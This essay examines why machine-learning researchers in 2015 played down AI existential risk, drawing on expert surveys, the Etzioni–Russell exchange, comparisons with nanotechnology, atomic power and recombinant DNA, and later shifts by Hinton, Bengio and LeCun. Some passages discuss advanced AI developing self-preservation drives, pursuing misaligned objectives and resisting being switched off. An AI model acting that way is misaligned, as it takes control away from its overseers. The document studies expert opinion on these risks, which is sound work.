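In December 2015 several of the quoted researchers discussed the subject in front of their colleagues at "Algorithms Among Us", a symposium at NIPS in Montreal. NIPS was one of the two leading machine-learning conferences, and almost 4,000 people attended it that year. The symposium's organisers warned in Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015) that machine-learning researchers had to join the public debate or "become the victim of it", as they thought had happened to genetic engineering.

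The programme in CSER's *NIPS 2015* (2015) lists Ng, LeCun, Legg, Dietterich and the psychologist Gary Marcus on a panel called "Human-level AI – if, how, and when?" Bostrom joined Ng, LeCun, Legg and others on a later panel about which research was worth starting "if we succeed".

LeCun and Ng both considered human-level AI too distant to spend time on and thought progress might stall again first, according to Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*. LeCun said he did not even like to talk about human-level intelligence, "because I don't know what that means really". He could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Ng argued that even superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, can't see more than five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, the moderator, replied that someone who knows nothing about the world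 beyond five years can't rule out human-level AI in twenty. Krakovna (2015) reports the exchange in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*.

Legg told the audience that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He meant that journalists made the danger sound imminent when it was not, and that researchers still gave the technical problems too little thought. His suggestions for research included ways to interrupt a running system, contain it, and keep its goals stable.

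Ng also said he was glad other people were working on such things, but it isn't clear whether he meant long-term safety. Krakovna writes that he endorsed long-term safety research as something somebody should do, though it was not his cup of tea. Conn's quotation is vaguer: "I'm actually glad there are other parts of society studying ethical parts of AI." The "ethical parts of AI" could easily mean jobs and privacy, and Ng told the same meeting that unemployment was the biggest challenge. Krakovna may have remembered a clearer remark that Conn left out, or may have heard more agreement than Ng intended.

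Conn concluded that the panellists disagreed mostly about when safety work should begin, not whether it should. That fits what LeCun had told Sofge in January. But Conn and Krakovna both wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which helped with the symposium and wanted more safety research. The organisers had also chosen speakers with a known interest in the subject. The symposium is therefore good evidence about Ng, LeCun and Legg, but weak evidence about the thousands of people who came to Montreal for other reasons.

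### The first survey, 2012–2013

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts between late 2012 and spring 2013, before the warnings on the timeline. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that such a machine would exist one day and to divide 100% among five answers to the question "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" The worst answer was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probability for the two bad outcomes.

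| Group | Replies | Extremely bad | On balance bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% | 17% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% | 12% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 6% | 13% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% | 13% |
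| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% | 13% |

Müller and Bostrom's summary gives the overall result, a chance of about one in three that things turn out bad or extremely bad. That figure depends heavily on whom they asked. The two groups from conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Müller had organised the first conference, whose participants mostly did no technical work, and he and Bostrom had hosted or organised the others, for people already committed to the idea of general AI. For the other two groups, which consisted mainly of technical researchers, the average for "extremely bad" is much lower:

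$$\frac{26 \times 6 + 29 \times 8}{26 + 29} \approx 7\%$$

The people who built AI systems were less worried than the people who theorised about them, as the press later suggested. On average, they still put the chance of an existential catastrophe, once such machines exist, at about one in fourteen. That average can mislead, because two or three very worried people in a group of 29 can raise it by several percentage points.

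Some people may have declined because they disliked the subject. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The invitation also told recipients that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the most-cited authors, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers are too few to settle the matter.

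The survey also covers all of AI, not just deep learning. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 40% of respondents included neural networks and 48% included cognitive science.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

A later survey sampled a group much closer to the researchers who produced the deep-learning results. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or at ICML, the other leading machine-learning conference. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so people with strong opinions on AI risk had no special reason to open it. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

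Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again assumed that this would happen at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, including "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5%, so at least half of those who answered gave it a probability of 5% or more. They were more hopeful than afraid, giving an extremely good outcome a median of 20%.

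In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace called the 5% worthy of special note, but added that it might be a "misuse of small probabilities". People who have to put a number in every box may write 5 when they mean "very unlikely". But a respondent who considered the danger absurd could have written 0.

The answers about Russell's argument don't depend on respondents' skill with small numbers. Respondents read his passage about "high-quality decisions", in which a capable machine pursues an objective that leaves out something people care about. They were then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" 11% said it was not a real problem, and 19% said it was not an important one. 70% called it at least moderately important, but only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field.

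The next question was how valuable it was to work on the problem "today, compared to other problems in AI". Of the respondents, 41% said less valuable, 22% said much less valuable, and about 8% said more valuable. So a majority accepted the argument, and a majority also thought the work could wait.

Grace and colleagues asked separately how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Of those who answered, 48% wanted it prioritised more than it was and 12% wanted it prioritised less. The survey's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying policies to spread AI's benefits, so a researcher could want more of both without fearing superintelligence.

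Some of the views quoted in the press were typical of the field. When Grace and colleagues showed survey respondents a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, half thought it unlikely to be broadly correct and 29% thought it likely, so many researchers would have agreed with Bengio and LeCun. Ng's remark about hundreds of years was less typical. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. But when the survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do all human jobs, a logically very similar question, the forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years. Because the answers shifted by decades with the wording, they are weak evidence against Ng, but they do show that researchers had no settled view on timing for him to represent.

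The location of the interviews may also have mattered. Respondents who had been undergraduates in North America put the even-odds date 74 years away, compared with 30 years for those who had been undergraduates in Asia. Reporters who relied on American-trained researchers would have heard later dates than the field as a whole gave.

Only 21% of the people surveyed responded, so the results could be biased. Grace and colleagues compared the respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied and found only small differences in background. Respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1, and their papers had fewer citations. Ng, LeCun and Bengio were senior and heavily cited, so they were slightly more like the people who had not replied. Seniority made no difference to the forecast dates, but Grace and colleagues do not report whether it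 affected opinions about danger.

Respondents answered the survey more than a year after the warnings, and some may have taken the warnings more seriously by then than they had in January 2015. But the warnings are unlikely to have created the concern from nothing, because the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, before any of the famous statements, gave catastrophe an average probability of 8%. The figures can't measure how opinion changed between the two surveys, because the surveys defined the machine differently and one reported an average while the other reported a median.

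### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni disliked Bostrom's reliance on surveys such as Müller's, and ran his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, surveyed 193 of its Fellows, researchers with a long record of important work, on his behalf. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

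Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5% of the Fellows. His article in MIT Technology Review was titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Some Fellows had sent comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprinted a few. One Fellow wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

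Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked on the 2016 survey, replied in MIT Technology Review. Their main objection was that Etzioni had only asked when superintelligent AI would arrive, and then assumed that anything more than 25 years away could not be a danger. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of the concern as evidence against it. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also pointed out that Etzioni's numbers would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

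They also argued, correctly, that the poll agreed with Müller and Bostrom's results. The most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and only an even chance of superintelligence following within thirty years. Most people with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016.

Dafoe and Russell were less fair in calling Etzioni's poll inferior without qualification. He got 80 replies from distinguished researchers, while Müller and Bostrom got 29 from their most-cited authors, at a lower response rate. If he had also asked about harm, his poll might have been the best available survey of senior opinion. Dafoe and Russell also wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but that figure includes outcomes that are merely "on balance bad", which a respondent might expect from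 mass unemployment.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his article had offered unique data and that journalists had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat". He came close to abandoning it when he told Inverse that harmful AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years, though not urgent.

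### How someone who took the problem seriously could sound dismissive

Etzioni's position was common. In the 2016 survey 70% of respondents considered Russell's problem at least moderately important, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, the two groups must overlap by at least

$$0.70 + 0.63 - 1 = 0.33$$

So about a third of respondents, and possibly more, thought the problem was real but that other work should come first. These views are compatible, because a researcher may expect better methods in twenty years, or may think that work on a hard problem in speech recognition will produce results sooner.

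Now suppose that a reporter asks such a person whether people should be worried about killer robots. The question combines the reality of the danger with its date, and adds the Terminator. An honest short answer is "no, not now", and a headline writer will drop the last two words. Rough numbers show how easily this can happen. A researcher who gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within nine years, and catastrophe a 5% chance if it arrives, would put the risk over those nine years at

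$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$$

These are the survey's combined figures, and probably few individuals held exactly this pair. Someone who did could call the danger remote, while someone else who accepted the same numbers could call a one-in-200 chance of human extinction within a decade an emergency.

The wording of the question had a similar effect within the survey. AI Impacts reports that 74 respondents described what they considered the most important misunderstandings behind public fears of AI. Thirteen wrote that people underestimate how far away general AI is, eleven that people wrongly expect AI to control or fight humans, and six that people imagine it as human-like or sentient. Only two wrote that people think general AI is further away than it is. Almost any of these answers could have appeared in an article by Sofge, yet they came from the same pool of researchers who mostly accepted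 Russell's argument when they read it in his own words.

Sofge's article was more accurate than its headline. He asked why anyone should listen to Gates when the people who knew the field saw superintelligence as "a low-priority research topic", and in 2016 most of those surveyed did rate the problem that way. But he also wrote that researchers were not worried about superintelligence catching them unawares "now or in the future", and his only evidence for that was the word of four people, all of whom had signed a letter asking for more research.

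## Why might the people closest to the results have been less alarmed?

The people closest to the results were less alarmed than others, though the difference was smaller than the press reported. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two mainly technical groups put the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 7% on average, and the two groups from conferences put it at about 22%. Such a gap could have several explanations, and more than one may be right.

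| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Researchers knew the systems' limits | People with more technical knowledge think human-level AI is further off |
| They were answering a film version of the risk | The same people take the danger more seriously when they see the argument itself |
| They had not read the published argument | Calm goes with unfamiliarity, and reading changes minds |
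| Employers, funders and colleagues rewarded calm | Company researchers are calmer than academics, and people say more in private than in public |
| People who fear a technology tend not to build it | Newcomers to the field are already calm when they arrive |

### Knowledge of the systems' limits

Ng, LeCun and Bengio all gave technical reasons for their calm, such as the programs' need for labelled examples. People outside the laboratories read about the successes but rarely saw the failures. If this explains why the researchers were less alarmed, their calm is some evidence about the risk, at least for the few years that followed.

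MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who build a technology are not always the ones who trust it most. He was a sociologist who had studied how engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Those who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement had gone into them and had some doubts. People who merely relied on the figures had fewer doubts. People who disliked missiles or were committed to a rival technology, such as bombers, had the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, the line starts at a middling height, dips into the trough of the title, and then climbs.

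MacKenzie's engineers doubted whether the technology would work as well as its backers believed. Similar doubts about neural networks make a person calmer about superintelligence, because the warnings assume that AI will eventually work extremely well. MacKenzie found the fewest doubts among people in roughly the position of an investor who hears a company's plans but never has to debug its code. Musk had invested in both DeepMind and Vicarious. LeCun, who built neural networks himself, had doubts and called Vicarious "mostly hype". Legg doesn't fit this pattern, since he was as close to the results as anyone and still gave human-level AI even odds by 2028. MacKenzie offered the curve only as a schematic summary of several pieces of research.

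The trough also depends on the assumption that the producers of a technology are its best judges. Lahsen questioned this in a 2005 paper, after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at identifying their models' shortcomings, and that producers were hard to separate from users because people at many sites contribute to a climate model. The two groups also overlapped in deep learning, where DeepMind's researchers used the Toronto group's code before they produced a capability result of their own.

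### The unread argument

It is hard to establish what the critics had read by 2015. The most direct complaint from the time is MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), a reply to the discussion that Lanier's essay had opened on Edge. MIRI thought some participants had fallen for common misconceptions and wrote that they "probably haven’t had time to read" Bostrom's recent book, but it was guessing, and it was defending its own case. MIRI also allowed that some participants might be answering arguments they had heard from other people.

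In 2021 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, listed several causes of scepticism about AI risk, including not having read the literature. He argued that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. He compared consulting them to asking a cement expert where to put the emergency exits. Other sceptics, he thought, had met only weak versions of the argument and felt entitled to dismiss the rest. He also blamed optimism, and a conflict of interest among people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development.

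Some of this is plausible, but Yampolskiy gives no figures for how many sceptics fit each description. He assumes they are mistaken and asks only why. He writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced, which doesn't easily account for someone like Hanson, who reviewed Russell's book in detail and still preferred to wait. The point about cement also applies to the people giving the warnings, since if building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers, neither does studying physics or running a software company.

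In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) ran a survey to understand why experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from Yampolskiy's 99% to LeCun's near zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Participants rated their knowledge of four technical concepts and four from the safety literature, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

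The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems. Etzioni and Russell had disagreed along much the same lines. The division was not sharp, however. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so some must have agreed with both. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

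Field's main explanation for the disagreement is unfamiliarity. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of a system to protect itself and pursue certain other subgoals whatever its final goal is. This is a central step in Russell's argument, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. The correlation was −0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was the strongest link between familiarity and belief that Field lists, but squaring it gives the share of the variation in answers that goes with familiarity:

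$$(-0.30)^2 = 0.09$$

Familiarity with the concept does not account for the other 91% of the variation. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5%.

Even this weak correlation may not mean that reading makes people worry, since people also read about subjects that already worry them. Although there were few safety researchers, they could have produced much of the correlation, because they knew the vocabulary and strongly disagreed with the claim that the risks are overstated. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement with that claim, while academics averaged 3.27. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI.

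Field also tested more directly whether unfamiliarity was keeping people calm. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random: Russell's essay on myths and moonshine from the Edge discussion, one of two other warnings, or a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If unfamiliarity was the reason, Russell's essay should have changed more minds than the Wired article. Respondents liked Russell's text best, but opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and they read for less than five minutes. The test could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support Yampolskiy's hope that education will remove the scepticism.

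One of Field's results supports the explanation based on technical limits. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced kind of statistical model, were more likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as the links with safety concepts. Safety researchers may again account for part of this correlation, because they knew less of the technical material and worried more.

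These people answered after ChatGPT's release and a decade of further argument about AI risk. Neither their answers nor a list of motives that Yampolskiy drew up in 2021 can show what Ng or LeCun had read in January 2015.

### The film version

A survey from 2016, close to the time, is better evidence that many researchers were rejecting the Terminator scenario and not Russell's argument. Most respondents took his argument seriously when they read it in his own words. Yampolskiy suspects that sensational coverage gave many researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk reminded them of Hollywood. Films still came up in Field's later survey, where one respondent said the top misconception was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies".

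This explains the ridicule in the dismissals better than it explains the low priority. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were shown the serious version, and most still ranked it below other work.

### Employers, funding and colleagues

Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook, and neither company would have wanted its chief AI researcher to call the technology a threat to humanity. Yampolskiy compares the industry to tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. But Bengio, who worked at a university, said much the same as LeCun in 2015 and 2016. Field's figures also show no consistent difference between industry and academia. The 18 respondents from industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), and slightly less that AGI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18). Organisations that work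 on AI safety may have the opposite incentive, since they depend on donors who think AI is dangerous.

Academics had their own reason to be cautious, because they feared another collapse in funding. LeCun had expressed this fear before the warnings began. A researcher with that fear would be careful with reporters and might speak more freely among colleagues. Hinton partly fits this pattern, because he sounded gloomier talking to Bostrom in May 2015 than he had in The Guardian the day before. But he was talking about political abuse of AI both times, so the difference was mainly in tone. LeCun doesn't fit at all, since he called for precautions in the press.

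A researcher may also keep quiet, or never look into the question, because worrying is bad for a career. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don’t AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), a blog post about the 2016 survey, imagines a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5%. The researcher has a 0.01% chance of dealing with it, and a 50% chance of losing the job by trying. Worrying then makes sense only if humanity matters at least

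$$\frac{0.5}{0.05 \times 0.0001} = 100{,}000$$

times as much to the researcher as the job does. Most people would say that it does, but the blogger would not have been surprised to find researchers acting otherwise. The post also suggests that researchers saw calm colleagues, assumed that they had a good reason, and did not investigate. If everyone does this, a whole field can be calm without anybody having checked. The blogger thought this might once have been the main explanation but was less likely by 2017, because leading researchers had begun to express uncertainty in public. All of this is conjecture. Nobody seems to have asked researchers in 2015 what they thought a worried paper would cost them.

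### Who goes into the field

A field can end up calm even if nobody in it learns anything reassuring. Suppose that half of the people able to do AI research fear the technology, and that 10% of them enter the field, compared with 30% of the others. The fearful then make up

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 25\%$$

of researchers, down from 50% of the people who could have joined. On this explanation their calm says little about the systems, because they brought it with them.

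Sorting of this kind is hard to distinguish from the effects of training. Ott and Weisenfeld tried to separate the two by surveying students about renewable energy, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and information technology. On most measures, advanced students saw less risk than beginners did. If the difference depended only on who chooses a subject, beginners would already have been as calm as advanced students. Either studying reassured the students or the worried ones left, and this comparison can't show which.

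Self-selection is a weaker explanation for AI than for a field like pesticide chemistry, since expecting dangerous machines was one of the reasons people went into AI. DeepMind's founders, who asked Google for an ethics board, are an example. Someone who is afraid of pesticides has little reason to become a pesticide chemist, but someone who expects superintelligence whatever happens may want to influence how it is built. Some worried people probably still stayed out of machine learning and went to philosophy departments or places like MIRI, where journalists counted them as outsiders.

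### Specialists and the public in other technologies

Research on specialists in other technologies gives little support to the idea that closeness generally makes people calm. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had tested whether experts see less risk than the public, and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or more accurately. In the more recent studies, the two groups also differed in social and demographic traits known to correlate with opinions about risk. A difference in perceived risk between mostly male engineers and a cross-section of the public may therefore have more to do with these traits than with the engineers' expertise.

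Later studies did find differences, but in both directions. *Radiation risk perception*, from the Belgian nuclear research centre, compared 332 experts with 1,020 members of the public. The experts were less worried than the public about nuclear waste and accidents, but more worried about medical X-rays and natural radiation.

Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, found a similar split over nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. They asked 363 leading American nanoscientists and 1,015 other adults identically worded questions. The public was more concerned about five of the seven dangers listed, including lost jobs, lost privacy and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more concerned about pollution and new health problems. Scheufele and colleagues noted that scientists and regulators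 had been debating the toxicity of these materials for some time, while the press had paid it little attention.

Nanoscientists discounted the robots from fiction and worried about a harm their colleagues were already studying. Littman likewise dismissed machines that wake up and turn on people, and worried about trading programs and power grids. This suggests that specialists respond to dangers that have a known mechanism and some data. This habit is sensible for most technologies, but it will lead them to neglect a danger that has no data yet, whether or not the danger is real.

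Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, compared different kinds of specialist, which is closer to the contrast between Ng and Russell. They surveyed 404 nanotechnology experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. Of those who developed the materials, 61% thought the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44% of those who studied health and environmental effects and 28% of those in government agencies. The developers were also the least likely to answer "don't know", at 11%, compared with 23% of the government group. This is the opposite of what MacKenzie's trough would predict, since the people who made the technology had the fewest doubts. However, the question was about risks and benefits, not how well the materials work.

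Yet a person's job was a poor guide to that person's opinion. Beaudrie and colleagues combined ratings of 14 uses of nanomaterials into one index of perceived risk. The government group averaged 0.26 and the developers −0.20, with standard deviations of 0.90 and 0.84. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the government group sees more risk than a randomly chosen developer is

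$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.26 - (-0.20)}{\sqrt{0.90^2 + 0.84^2}}\right) \approx 65\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A coin toss would give 50%. Membership of a group explained about 4% of the variation between individuals. Attitudes did much better, above all how risky a person considered other technologies, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Once Beaudrie and colleagues took these and other personal characteristics into account, the effect of the group disappeared. A career can shape attitudes, so the job may still matter indirectly. But if AI is anything like nanotechnology, a reporter who knew only that someone built neural networks could have predicted very little about how worried that person was.

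### Rutherford and the atom

When Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, he was making a narrower claim than is usually remembered. According to Today in Science History, The Times reported that he dismissed anyone who expected a source of power "from transformation of these atoms". The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that he was discussing nuclear reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and calls the remark perfectly reasonable in that context.

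The arithmetic supported him. Splitting a lithium atom with a proton releases about 17 million electronvolts, and accelerating the proton took roughly half a million. About one proton in 34 would have had to split an atom for the process to release as much energy as it used, but far fewer than one in a million did.

Szilard's idea made this calculation irrelevant. If a neutron splits an atom and the atom releases two more neutrons, each of those can split another, and no accelerator has to pay for them. After 80 such steps the number of atoms splitting is

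$$2^{80} \approx 10^{24}$$

which is about as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's own laboratory. Rutherford was right about the method he knew best and wrong about what physicists would do with a particle found down the corridor.

Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he also feared people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. But only his opinion that nobody had a way to get at that energy became famous. The same thing happened to LeCun, whose call for precautions appeared under a dismissive headline.

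Szilard is an odd example of an outsider who sees further than the experts. He was a trained physicist, though he had no laboratory at the time. In March 1939 he helped show experimentally that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which put him as close to the results as anyone. He recalled having little doubt that night that the world was "headed for grief".

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, and they raised the alarm themselves. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA that could carry it into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues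 published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone certain experiments, including those with genes from tumour viruses. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed it, although they had led the work that made the technique practical.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, where Horvitz would gather AI researchers 34 years later. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. Over the following years, researchers found the technique much safer than they had feared, and the US government relaxed its rules.

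Berg and his colleagues spoke up even though they were at least as close to their results as Ng and LeCun were to theirs, and had careers and funding to protect. Neither closeness nor self-interest, then, is enough to keep a field quiet. But the biologists could point to a specific dangerous experiment without having to forecast any discovery. Berg could have done it within months, in a bacterium that might infect the people in his laboratory, and he could choose not to. A deep-learning researcher in 2015 knew of no such experiment to call off. Training another network on Atari games endangered nobody, and the machine described in the warnings depended on ideas that no one had yet had.

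Two cases can't establish a rule, and people remember Rutherford's remark because it was proved wrong so quickly. Plenty of experts have called a technology remote and been right for decades. But the two cases suggest which questions the people closest to a technology can answer well. They can judge the next experiment better than outsiders can, though Berg's generation overestimated the danger of even that. Rutherford was wrong about a method that did not yet exist, and most of the questions reporters asked Ng and LeCun were also about methods that did not yet exist.

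## Did the same researchers change their minds when AI improved?

By late 2026 AI could do many things that no program could do in 2015, and most of the researchers journalists had quoted were still giving interviews. Hinton and Bengio had become alarmed. Hassabis had once said human-level AI was many decades away, but now expected it in a few years. LeCun and Ng still dismissed the danger, partly for new reasons. Suleyman had taken both sides within a few months.

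Most of them talk about one advance, the large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That May, Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever, Gates and all three founders of DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The open letter of January 2015 did not contain the word "extinction".

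### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio gives the fullest account of a change of mind, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Before 2023 he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He also thought it would be quite different from current methods, and that nobody could therefore design safety mechanisms for it yet. Ng and Hanson made a similar argument.

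Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He says he understood its argument about misaligned objectives intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he calls "completely unexpected". In 2016 he had told Knight that understanding language would require combining deep learning with reasoning and logic. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, and he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental except the amount of computing power and data. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

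Bengio attributes his change of mind to two capability results. A book had already made him aware of the argument but had not persuaded him. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply the reasoning that language models lacked, so part of his evidence came from his own laboratory.

Yoshua Bengio suspects that the reasons for his earlier calm were not purely technical. He writes that researchers want to think of their work as good, which leads them towards reassuring arguments. Unlike fear of an employer, this motive would affect a university professor as much as anyone at Facebook. By October 2025 he was telling the Wall Street Journal that major risks could arrive in five to ten years, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. He had founded a non-profit, LawZero, with $30 million to build AI that makes predictions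 but takes no actions. Etzioni's side of the 2015 argument could have proposed the same remedy, since such an AI would be intelligent without being autonomous.

Hinton, who had expected full AI no sooner than 2070, left Google in May 2023. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he told Metz (2023) of The New York Times, and added that he no longer thought so. That month he also spoke to Heaven (2023) for MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build*, which attributes his change of view to GPT-4.

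He had a theoretical reason too, which Bengio credits to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that spring. Identical copies of a digital network can pass on what they have learned by exchanging their weights, while people have to talk, at about 39 bits per second. To pass on a billion weights of 16 bits each at that speed would take

$$\frac{10^9 \times 16}{39} \approx 4.1 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds} \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

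of talking without a break, and the largest models have far more weights than that. Hinton concluded that a machine which matched human intelligence would soon exceed it.

His view of control hardly changed. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He had said nearly the same to The New Yorker in 2015. GPT-4 mainly changed when he expected the problem to arise.

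Hinton also told the Toronto audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. That doesn't fit what he told Bostrom in 2015, when he placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless" because he expected governments to abuse the technology. Fortune (2026) gave his odds of human extinction as 10% to 20% within three decades, but *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an October interview, quotes him in its headline as saying 1%. He may have had different periods or outcomes in mind. That same month, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

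### LeCun

LeCun interprets the same results differently. In his 2023 interview with TIME, he said the success of language models had surprised him and others in the field. But he called the models an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines, which repeats his 2014 warning about the brick wall. He also said Hinton had become worried because Hinton thought the models were smarter than they are.

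LeCun has had to change what he describes as the obstacle, however. In 2015 and 2016, Ng and Bengio said that machines lacked a good way of learning without labelled examples. Language models learn this way, because the next word in a text serves as the right answer and nobody has to supply it. LeCun had recommended such methods for years. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that he had been working on video and did not expect the success to come mainly in text. A program can assign a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict an abstract description of a scene, without the details nobody could predict, and use it to plan.

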